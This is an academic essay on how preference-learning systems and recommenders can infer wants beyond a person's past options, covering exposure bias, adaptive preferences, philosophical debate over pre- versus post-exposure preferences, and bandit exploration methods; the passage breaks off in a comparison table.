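# Exploration and Option Expansion as Ways to Learn Preferences Beyond Past Exposure

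## Why past choices leave wider preferences unknown

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Examples include a film service that ranks titles by what a subscriber has watched, and an AI agent that shops or makes bookings for someone using a model fitted to their past choices. The data covers only the options the person has had. Those options may have been few because the person had little money, lived far from any shops, or lived under customs that ruled out most of what other people do. A preference learner may treat those limits as preferences and keep offering the same narrow range of options.

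Option expansion means deliberately widening what a person sees or can obtain. A music service does this when it mixes unfamiliar songs into a playlist, and a public programme does it when it pays for people to try something new. A learner can find out things from people's responses that it could not learn from their past choices, though it is harder to tell how much those responses reveal about lasting preferences.

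### What a choice reveals

The idea that choices disclose preferences comes from economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparison in which a person ranks X above Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without mentioning mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices, which they called revealed preference. In its simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if and only if she chose X from some set of options that also contained Y.

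If a person chose consistently from every possible set of options, we could infer her ranking of all the options. But people choose from only a few sets, and we can't infer from those choices how they would rank an option that was missing from every set.

Modern preference learners typically use statistics to give each option a score, such as the predicted chance that the person will take it, and adjust the scores until they fit the record of past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which studies AI agents that work from people's past choices, acknowledges that a limited number of observations usually cannot determine a preference. More observations ease that problem, but they don't help with options the person never had.

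### Two shoppers and no fish

Ruth lives in a town where no shop sells fresh fish. Dana passes a fishmonger every day but dislikes fish. After fifty weeks of shopping, neither has bought any. If the rest of their purchases also match, a model fitted only to purchases has to give both women the same low score for fish. The score is right for Dana, but Ruth couldn't have bought fresh fish even if she wanted it, so the lack of fish in her purchases doesn't show whether the score is right for her.

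They differ in exposure, which requires an option to reach a person in a form she can notice and take up. Ruth is a constrained user, which means that money, place, rules, custom or lack of information has limited her past options.

In notation, let $a=1$ in a week when fish is on offer to the shopper and $a=0$ when it is not, and let $\theta$ be the chance that she buys it in a week when it is on offer. A week without a purchase has probability $1-\theta$ if $a=1$. If $a=0$ it has probability 1, whatever $\theta$ may be. After fifty such weeks, Bayes' rule gives

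$$\text{Dana: } p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\,(1-\theta)^{50} \qquad\qquad \text{Ruth: } p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the belief before any data came in. Suppose the prior treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely, so that its average is one half. Dana's fifty refusals pull the average down to 1/52, about 2 percent. Ruth's average stays at one half, and it would stay there after five thousand weeks. A learner with no information about $a$ applies Dana's formula to both women.

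*Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) presents a recommender that separates dislike from lack of exposure. Liang and colleagues observed that users never see most items in a large catalogue, or may live too far from a restaurant to eat there, yet many systems treat an unclicked item as one the user dislikes. Their model estimates the probability that the user had each unclicked item as an option at all. This probability is lower for items the model predicts the user would like more. With a prior exposure probability of one half and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives an unclicked item an exposure probability of about 0.29 if its predicted preference is 0, and about 0.05 if it is 2. The second item therefore gets less than a fifth of the first item's weight when the model estimates the user's tastes.

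This is an improvement, but it requires a prediction of how much the user will like an option. For an option the user never had, that prediction has to come from something other than the user's experience with it.

### Borrowing from other goods and other people

Practical systems usually extrapolate Ruth's score rather than leave it at the prior. A standard technique, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products to get a predicted score. Ruth's numbers come from everything else she buys, and the numbers for fish come from everyone's record with fish. If Ruth buys tinned sardines, and sardine buyers elsewhere also buy fresh fish, her score for fresh fish goes up.

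Inferring preferences from past choices often works. Liang and colleagues found that their model matched or beat a leading method on records of music listening, clicks on scientific papers, saved references and visits to venues. But those records show what people did with the options they had, so they are weaker evidence of what people would do with other options.

Extrapolating from other people's data can go wrong because Ruth's closest matches may well be her neighbours, who share her shops and income as well as some of her tastes. They buy no fresh fish either, so the model then has thousands of blanks instead of fifty and becomes more confident in a low score that reflects what the town's shops sell.

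Location data helps up to a point. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a New Yorker's failure to visit a restaurant is much more informative about her tastes if the restaurant is in New York than if it is in Las Vegas. A model with the locations can weigh the two cases differently. A system that knew about Ruth's town could likewise give less weight to the gaps in her record, but it still would not know whether she likes fish. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) also argues that modelling exposure in this way leaves the estimates biased, because it does not deal with the fact that the gaps are not random.

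Evidence from people who did try an option can also mislead, because they chose to try it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe a survey that compared users' ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items users had picked themselves. Users tended to pick and rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or bad. People who buy fish presumably expected to enjoy it, so their enthusiasm may overstate how much Ruth would like it, just as her neighbours' blanks may understate it.

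Chen and colleagues give the general fault a mathematical form. Let $f(u,i)$ be the model's prediction for user $u$ and item $i$, let $r_{ui}$ be the true response, and let $\delta$ measure the error between them. A designer wants a low average error over all users $U$ and all items $I$:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{|U||I|}\sum_{u,\,i} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(f(u,i),\, r_{ui})\big]$$

Training minimises the average error over only the observed pairs. If those pairs are not a representative sample of all pairs, the model that fits the record best is not necessarily the best overall, and the gap remains however large the record grows. Testing the model on a held-out part of the record will not reveal the problem, because the same pairs are missing there too.

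### When the wish is missing too

One reason not to just ask people what they want is that they are poor at describing it. In an incentivised online experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that past choices were more useful to an AI agent overall than written instructions, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into a prompt. The advantage varied a good deal from person to person.

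The other reason applies only to constrained users. Ruth may say she does not care for fish, and mean it, because she has never been able to get any. This would be an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by a lack of alternatives. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, online 2016), takes the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this because he is sure he will not get them, so his opinion is a bad reason for keeping them from him. Elster points out that a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would still see no loss in doing so, since the fox does not want them.

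In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) writes that the downtrodden "lack the courage to desire" things that luckier people desire with easy confidence. Elster's fox has come to think worse of the grapes, but Sen's poor person may value the thing as much as anyone and have lost hope of getting it. In Sen's case, a credible new option might bring the desire out fairly quickly, while in Elster's, the person's opinion of the option may have to change first. Researchers can't reliably distinguish the two cases from purchase records or questionnaires.

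Sen also distrusts choice as evidence because people act for many motives besides their own good, such as benefiting a great aunt. A shopper who buys fish every Friday for her great aunt may have the same purchase record as someone who loves fish.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) extends the argument to politics. She argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and her list of central human capabilities includes items that many women have not wanted for themselves. She admits that this looks paternalistic. Part of her reply is that the political goal is to make people able to do these things while leaving them free to choose whether to do them.

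In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reviews the evidence on how common adaptation is. She cites a study by Tania Burchardt that used a survey following people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. David Clark, however, judged that the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support. Robeyns also cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outside observers can mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind. For example, an observer might decide that Ruth had talked herself out of fish when she merely had no fishmonger.

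### How a recommender repeats what it was given

A recommender can itself limit Ruth's options, in addition to the outside limits described so far. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the system collects data from users, fits a model to the data, and uses the model to make recommendations. These recommendations determine what users see, and therefore what data the system can collect next.

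Suppose fresh fish was hard to buy in Ruth's town until a grocery delivery service that stocks it started delivering there. The service imports her old purchases, which include no fish, and gives fish a low score, so fish never appears on the pages she sees. She doesn't buy any, so the next round of training data also contains no fish purchases, even though she could now have fish delivered.

Scores that are too high tend to correct themselves. If the service overrated liver, it would show Ruth liver, she would ignore it, and the score would fall. But the service doesn't show her the options it underrates, so she has no chance to correct those scores by choosing them.

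Engineers at Google describe the same process on large platforms. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that users give feedback only on what the system shows them, and that training on this feedback strengthens their existing profiles, so they end up with an increasingly narrow set of content. The reasoning is hard to fault, but the size of the effect in practice is much less clear. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and found that results often conflict. Observational studies struggle to separate the recommender's influence from other causes. Experiments do this better, but treated users' choices still affect the comparison group, and platforms seldom open their own trials to outsiders.

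### Ways of widening the options

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means choosing what to offer partly to learn from the response, and not only for its expected value now. Bandit theory, which models repeated choice under uncertainty mathematically, is used to work out how much exploration is worthwhile. Su and colleagues distinguish user exploration, which introduces people to novel content, from item exploration, which gives new or little-known content a chance to reach an audience. Only user exploration aims to discover a person's unknown tastes.

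A system can also randomise exposure by choosing some options at random, so that what a person sees no longer depends on the model's existing predictions about her. Chen and colleagues list random data of this kind among the ways to break the feedback loop. Designers can add a diversity objective, a term in the recommender's goal that rewards variety within a list or over time. Some designers aim for serendipity, which means recommending things that are both unexpected and welcome.

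All of these work inside an existing catalogue, so none would have helped Ruth while her town had no fish. Someone has to make a new option available by opening a shop, cutting a price or lifting a rule, and it matters how much help comes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) distinguishes formal from real freedom with the example of a woman who has the right to vote but no transport to her nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Opening a fish counter in Ruth's supermarket is access alone, because it adds an option without money, help or encouragement to try it. Adding a voucher and a cooking lesson makes it a supported trial.

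Observing past choices and expanding someone's options produce different evidence. If Ruth walks past the fish counter for a year, she may dislike fish, find it too expensive, or not know how to cook it. A voucher for fish and a cooking lesson remove some of those explanations but add a new one, since she may buy fish only because someone else is paying. It therefore matters whether a changed choice lasts after the subsidy, prompt or extra exposure has ended.

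Suppose Ruth still buys fish a year after the vouchers stop. Her purchases could reflect taste discovery, which means finding out by trial that one likes something, where the liking did not depend on the trial. They could also reflect taste formation, which means coming to like something because of repeated exposure to it. Both are plausible with food, since habituation seems to partly determine food preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

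Ruth's pre-exposure preference is what she prefers before she has any real experience of fish, and her post-exposure preference is what she prefers afterwards. Which of the two a learner ought to serve is disputed. The difference is serious for a system that picks the exposures itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. A test of only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences therefore cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people come to want.

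## Whether preferences before or after exposure should count

Maya grew up in a quiet village and would rather live there than in the city. If she spent a year in the city, she would come to prefer the city. After another year in the village, she would prefer the village again. A preference learner that helps her look for homes could predict all of this correctly, but the predictions would not settle which home to suggest, because her preferences before and after exposure favor different homes.

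| When Maya gives the rating | Village life | City life |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 4 |
| After a year in the city | 3 | 7 |
| After another year in the village, whether or not she has been away | 6 | 4 |

Each number is an invented rating of how much she values that kind of life as a whole. Philosophers disagree about which of these ratings are relevant to what is good for her. More data would not help answer that question, since the learner already has the facts.

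### People who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed judging whether one pleasure is better in quality than another by asking people who know both. A pleasure is better in quality if people "competently acquainted with both" would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even though they know the better one brings more discontent. If the judges disagree, the majority decides, and Mill thought there could be no appeal from their verdict. By this test, Ruth, the shopper whose town has no fresh fish, cannot judge fish until she has eaten some.

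Mill also required the judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. He thought people lose their intellectual tastes when they have no time or opportunity to indulge them. They then turn to lesser pleasures because those are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy. Mill would not count these people as judges even though they have tried both. The condition is reasonable but hard to apply fairly. A defender of the test can dismiss anyone who prefers the "lower" pleasure as having lost the capacity for the higher one, and then no evidence could count against the verdict.

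The test also assumes that the order of the experiences doesn't matter. If we surveyed people like Maya who had lived in both places, they would prefer the place where they live now, so the majority would depend on how many current residents of each place we happened to ask. A majority preference is also a poor guide to what any one person prefers, since Dana dislikes fish however many other people love it.

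### A better-informed version of the same person

Two later philosophers also held that knowledge qualifies a judge, but their judge was an idealised version of the person herself. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person confronts the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Peter Railton's version (1986) works more like advice. Shemmer describes it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) as the view that something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want it. The definition uses "want" twice because the two selves have different needs. A fully informed Ruth already knows how to cook fish and doesn't need a lesson, but she could want the actual Ruth to want one.

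Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why people find accounts based on informed preferences attractive. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone may likewise take no interest in pineapple because he does not know he would love it. If informed preferences are the ones that count, a preference learner has a good reason to explore, because choices made in ignorance are weak evidence of those preferences.

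However, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued that the approach is unworkable. The informed self has to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and some lives are hard to combine in one mind. In one of his examples, part of living an Amish life is not knowing what many other lives are like, so an adviser who remembers those other lives can't experience it as an Amish person does. Wiping the adviser's memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end might avoid this problem, but it is unclear how anyone would react to having them all at once, or why that reaction should settle what is good for the original person.

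In a 1995 article, Connie Rosati makes two related objections to full-information accounts. Norlin (1995) sets them out in a review. The first is that the adviser may care about different things from the person she advises. For example, the adviser has to empathise with people to understand how much it hurts them when a friend freely points out their faults. If the person she advises has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to that person.

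The second objection is that some experiences change the person who is judging them. Eating liquorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, so she can still compare it with peach. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of obtuseness is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either.

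Norlin doubts that Rosati showed such an adviser to be impossible rather than just very hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments apply only if "full information" means knowing everything about the options. She might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Similarly, Shemmer argues that the informed self can't reasonably want someone to acquire a desire she has no rational way of acquiring, so its advice depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This weaker standard is closer to what a preference learner can do, since it can offer a description, a sample or a visit, but never complete knowledge.

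Even the weaker standard doesn't help Maya much. She can know everything in her table and prefer the village today, then know the same things after a year in the city and prefer the city. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers whether a person's different selves would agree if they knew about the change. They would if the desire is conditional on its own persistence. A bachelor who wants to be married only if he would still want it once married will drop the wish if he learns that he wouldn't. Ideals aren't conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in the future wants it even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. Learning that she would get used to noise may change Maya's mind if she likes the village because it is quiet, but it probably won't if she believes she belongs with her family there.

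### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

A person following standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that for some choices we don't have these values.

Paul starts from the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it. Paul adds that before leaving the room, Mary also can't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how intensely, so she can't put a value on it.

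Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is both for most people. Paul concludes that someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her can't decide rationally, whatever she chooses. Reading other parents' accounts doesn't solve this, just as hearing about Vegemite doesn't tell anyone how it tastes. Cautious rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't solve it either, because they still need a value for each outcome.

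Several replies accept that such experiences are new but deny that people know nothing about them. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can partly know what a new experience would be like from its resemblance to familiar ones, often well enough to estimate how desirable it would be. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Zimmerman (2020) describes a statistical model of how people could form such expectations by combining past experience and current preferences with what they know of how the world is organised.

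These replies seem right about most of what a preference learner recommends. Ruth has eaten tinned sardines, so fresh fish is less new to her than red is to Mary. The learner also only has to estimate how much she would value fresh fish, not how it tastes to her, and it can get a rough estimate from people like her. Paul's argument is still a reason to expect large errors when an option is unlike anything the person knows. A trial is then the best evidence, but this works only for options like Vegemite, because nobody can become a parent for a month and then undo it.

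### Lives that endorse themselves

Maya would be happy with either choice. Bykvist discusses a bigger choice with the same structure. A philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he leads. Asking him afterwards whether he chose well is pointless, because he will say yes either way.

One of Bykvist's number grids fits this case if we take Oxford as the first life. A positive number means the man favours a life, zero means he is neutral, and a negative number means he disfavours it.

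| The life he actually leads | His attitude to Oxford | His attitude to Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden | 6 | 8 |

Bykvist's solution is to compare only the diagonal entries of the grid, which show how the man would feel about Oxford while living in Oxford and about Sweden while living in Sweden. His attitude in each place towards life in the other doesn't count. He would be neutral about his life in Oxford and strongly favour his life in Sweden, so Sweden is better for him by 8 to 0.

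If the numbers in the bottom row are swapped, the man rates Oxford at 8 and Sweden at 6 when he lives in Sweden. He then prefers Oxford whichever life he leads, which suggests that Oxford is better for him. But he would be indifferent to his life in Oxford and would favour his life in Sweden, so only the Swedish life is good for him. Bykvist shows that these two ways of basing well-being on attitudes contradict each other, and he gives up the one based on comparative preference. He does not see regret as an objection, because the 6 is the man's attitude to his Swedish life as a whole, including any regret he feels in it.

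*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example that makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two set menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. After either pill, she prefers the chocolate to the lemon. She should still choose the first menu, because she will love what she eats.

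For Maya, Bykvist's view favours the city by 7 to 6, and her present rating of 4 for city life doesn't count. This result depends on whether a 7 from Maya in the city expresses a stronger attitude than a 6 from Maya in the village. That may be false even if she fills in the same form both times, because people may well adjust how they use a scale when they move. A learner that only ranks options can't apply Bykvist's view, since rankings don't show how strong her attitudes are.

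### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew agrees that a life's value should come from the attitudes a person has within that life, but he also counts what she thinks before she chooses. He treats a person as something like a company made up of her selves at different times, with the present self as its chief executive. She should decide on behalf of all of them, using a weighted average:

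$$U_G(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, U_i(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible history of the world, $U_i(w)$ is how highly she values that history at time $i$ within it, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. She has some obligation to give some weight to every self, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices for her may deserve more weight. She may give less weight to a future self whose memories and values have little in common with her own.

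Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through two cases about adopting a child, giving the present self three times the weight of the future self. In the first, a man values child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but if he adopts he will value parenthood at 128. Parenthood scores $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$, and child-free life stays at 12. In the second, he values parenthood at 128 and child-free life at 120, but adopting would lower these to 12 and 8. Parenthood scores 99 and child-free life 120, even though he would prefer parenthood both before and after adopting. He is better off child-free with a slight regret than as a parent who gets little from his life.

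The second verdict seems right to both methodical critics and enthusiasts, but the first is harder to accept. Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately steer this man towards adopting, although he currently prefers not to. With these weights, any future rating above 24 would outweigh his current preference.

With the same weights, Maya should stay in the village. City life scores $\tfrac34 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 7 = 4.75$ against 6 for the village, and it would score higher only if her present self had less than a third of the weight. The result also depends on how many selves we count. If her present self and each later year count equally, the city scores higher once she has more than two later years there. If we add twenty past years in which she felt as she does today, she would need more than forty-two later years in the city for it to score higher.

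A preference learner therefore has to find the weights as well as the ratings. Pettigrew suggests looking at what a person says about her future selves, at her past choices, and at what other people say and choose. If Maya says she doesn't recognise herself in the city-dweller she would become, that is evidence that she gives that future self little weight. But he admits that people often haven't set any weights before they have to choose, in which case there are none for the learner to find.

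### The authority of the person who has to choose

The case for pre-exposure preferences starts from the idea that a life belongs to the person leading it. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), holds that we must judge whether someone acted prudently by that person's own concept of the good, though he recognizes that this concept changes over a lifetime. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. A learner that moves Maya to the city because of what she will think later is judging her by goals she doesn't yet have.

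A second argument is that whoever controls the exposure can also produce people's approval of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. Under this test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Sunstein later saw a problem with the test. If a nudge changes what someone values, she will approve of it only because of that change.

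Later approval can also be a bad reason for a choice even when nobody has manipulated it. In an example that Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months avoids that risk. She should wait, even though she would love a child conceived now, wouldn't swap it for any other, and so would be glad she hadn't waited.

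A learner can respect Maya's present preferences and still change what she is exposed to. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. A learner that suggested an evening with Gail would be changing his preferences in a direction he already wants. Similarly, if Maya is curious about who she would become in the city, her present preferences give her a reason to try it. The learner could ask whether she is curious, and tell her that people who move usually come to prefer the city. It should also ask whether she would be glad to have been steered, since, as Pettigrew notes, some people would rather make their own mistakes.

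A constrained user's preferences before exposure carry less authority, because they may be adaptive. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are still fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference separates these from the bad ones. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to prefer it. If she stands by that preference on reflection, it would be odd to tell her that she really wants to run. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dale Dorsey, 2017) goes further, arguing that even when an adaptive preference is troubling, the fact that it adapted is not the reason.

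The usual reply is that a person's appraisal can adapt along with her preference. Someone who grew up believing that she deserves little may reflect carefully and still endorse having little. The runner also knows what running is like, whereas Ruth would be endorsing a life without fish having never known the alternative. Bruckner's test is therefore more convincing for people who have lost an option than for people who never had it.

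Elster offered a different way to tell adaptation from learning, which is to check whether the change reverses. If a year in the city had taught Maya something about city life, she should still know it after going home, and her preference should last. It doesn't, so by this standard she gets used to wherever she is, and neither preference has much claim to be better informed.

### Stable tastes and growing skill

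The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker rejected the idea that tastes change in the first place. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills. Their best-known example is music. What a listener wants is musical appreciation, which she produces from listening time and skill:

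$$M = f(t, S)$$

Here $M$ is the appreciation she gets, $t$ is the time she spends listening, and $S$ is her stock of skill, which grows with past listening. As $S$ rises, she gets more appreciation from each hour. She may therefore listen more, even though her desire for appreciation has not grown.

On this reading, Maya's year in the city taught her how to enjoy it, and her village skills faded while she was away. Suppose the ratings measure what she gets from each year. She would get 4 from her first year in the city and 7 from every later one, compared with 6 a year in the village. Moving would leave her 2 worse off in the first year and 1 better off in each later year, so she would benefit overall if she stayed for more than two further years. The calculation is the same as when her present and future selves were given equal weight, except that the 4 is now what she would get from a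 year in the city as a beginner, rather than her present opinion of city life.

If Stigler and Becker are right, Ruth's earlier and later preferences don't conflict, because she has only one set of tastes. A cooking lesson is then an investment in her skill, and she is unenthusiastic about fish at first mainly because she can't cook it yet. The theory's weakness is that an unmeasured change in skill could explain almost any change in behaviour. It is testable only when researchers measure practice or skill separately from the choices they want to explain.

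### What a learner could aim at

In many everyday cases, the designer doesn't have to choose between these views. If Ruth is happy to try fish, likes it and goes on liking it, nearly all of them support offering it to her. They conflict when the option changes the person who judges it, and the designer then has to choose which preferences to count.

| Target | What the learner has to observe |
|---|---|
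| Her preference today | Her choices and stated wishes, with a record of which options she really had |
| The verdict of people who have tried both (Mill) | Choices by people who know both options, took them in different orders and can still enjoy either |
| Her informed preference (Brandt, Railton) | How her wishes change as she gets facts and samples, and how much she is able to take in |
| Her attitude to each life while she leads it (Bykvist) | How strongly she would favour each life once settled in it, on a scale that keeps its meaning |
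| A weighted average over her life (Pettigrew) | Her ratings before and after the change, and the weight she gives to each self |
| The preference she endorses on reflection (Bruckner) | Her own view of the preference and of how she came to have it |
| Her stable taste, given her skills (Stigler and Becker) | Prices, practice, and how her enjoyment changes as skill builds up or fades |

Maya's past choices are evidence only for the first of these, and only if the learner knows which homes she could have had. A year in the city would show how she feels there, but not how she would have felt if she had stayed. To estimate that, the learner needs data on other people who started out like her and did stay. It also has to follow both groups long enough to see whether their preferences settle. It should ask them how much they value the lives they have, as well as which life they prefer.

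## What bandit theory says exploration can find out, and at what cost

To learn whether Ruth likes fresh fish, a preference learner has to offer her some, even though something she already enjoys may look like the better choice. Bandit theory studies this trade-off. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with different payouts and can learn about each one only by playing it.

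In the basic version, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out, a learner has $K$ options and $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one option and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know, and it never sees what the other options would have paid. Let $\mu(a)$ be the average reward of option $a$, $\mu^*$ the average reward of the best option, and $a_t$ the option picked in round $t$. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always having picked the best option:

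$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per round stays constant. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss shrinks towards zero, which is the usual minimum standard for a bandit algorithm.

### Ruth's Friday dinners

Suppose the grocery delivery service now chooses Ruth's dinner every Friday. She enjoys chicken half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. She has never had fresh fish, and the service thinks she is equally likely to enjoy it 70% or 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.4. A greedy system, which always picks the option with the highest expected reward, serves chicken. The service learns nothing about fish from serving chicken, so its estimate for fish stays at 0.4 and Ruth gets chicken every week. If she would have enjoyed fish 70% of the time, she loses an average of 0.2 in reward each week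 for as long as she stays with the service.

Suppose that ten fish dinners are enough to tell which it is. (If each dinner is either a success or a failure, treating four or more successes as the good case gives the wrong answer about 1 percent of the time.) The expected loss over the ten dinners is $10 \times (0.5 - 0.4) = 1$. After that there is an even chance that fish is better by 0.2 in every remaining week, so over 100 weeks the expected gain is $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times 90 = 9$. The gain equals the loss at week 20. Anyone who leaves sooner is worse off on average, by 0.5 if they leave after 15 weeks.

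Much of this loss comes from fixing the number of trials in advance. A single fish dinner gives up 0.1 in expected reward compared with chicken and succeeds with probability 0.4. A success raises the chance that fish is the good kind from 1/2 to 7/8, and its expected reward to 0.625. If the service continues with fish after a success and returns to chicken after a failure, each later week gains $0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.05$ on average, which makes up the initial loss by week three. Over 100 weeks, though, this plan gains only 4.85, compared with 8 for the ten dinners, because one dinner is weak evidence. How much to explore therefore depends on how long the person will stay, which the service often doesn't know.

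In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when a greedy system can get stuck like this. The cause is a "decoy", a false set of rewards that the results of the system's own greedy choices would never contradict. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for chicken and 0.7 for fish. Rewards of 0.5 for chicken and 0.1 for fish are then a decoy, because they make chicken the best choice, and choosing only chicken would never show that the figure for fish is wrong. They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy system has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on it forever. If the two rewards were known to add up to 1.2, there would be no decoy, because learning that chicken's reward is 0.5 would reveal that fish's is 0.7.

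Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, prove that if a greedy user is still learning her own tastes and an assistant repeats her most frequent choice, both can settle permanently on the worse option.

### Three rules for exploring

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy. In each round, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks the one with the best average reward so far. It then updates that option's average. *Online Learning* (2018) points out that with a constant $\varepsilon$, regret still grows in proportion to time. If fish gives a reward of 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, Ruth gets fish in 5 percent of weeks and loses an average of 0.02 a week forever.

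Lowering $\varepsilon$ over time fixes this. Slivkins shows that if $\varepsilon$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, regret grows only about as fast as $t^{2/3}$. A faster decline can reduce regret further, but the designer has to know roughly how much better the best option is than the others. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), performance gets worse quickly if that estimate is inaccurate.

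Epsilon-greedy also wastes trials on options that are almost certainly bad. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, but the third could easily be better. Epsilon-greedy still gives both the same share of its random trials.

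The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, gives each option a bonus for being little known. It tries every option once, and from then on picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the option's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. An option can score highly because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to pick it.

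Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses chance instead of a bonus. For options that succeed or fail, the learner starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Its belief about an option is then a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ (successes plus one) and $\beta$ (failures plus one). Each round, it draws a success rate from each option's distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and adds the result to that option's record. The chance that it picks an option equals the probability that the option is best, given the evidence so far.

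| Option's record | Share of epsilon-greedy's random trials | UCB score if $T$ = 10,000 | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 successes in 1,000 | 1/3 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 400 successes in 1,000 | 1/3 | 0.54 | 0 |
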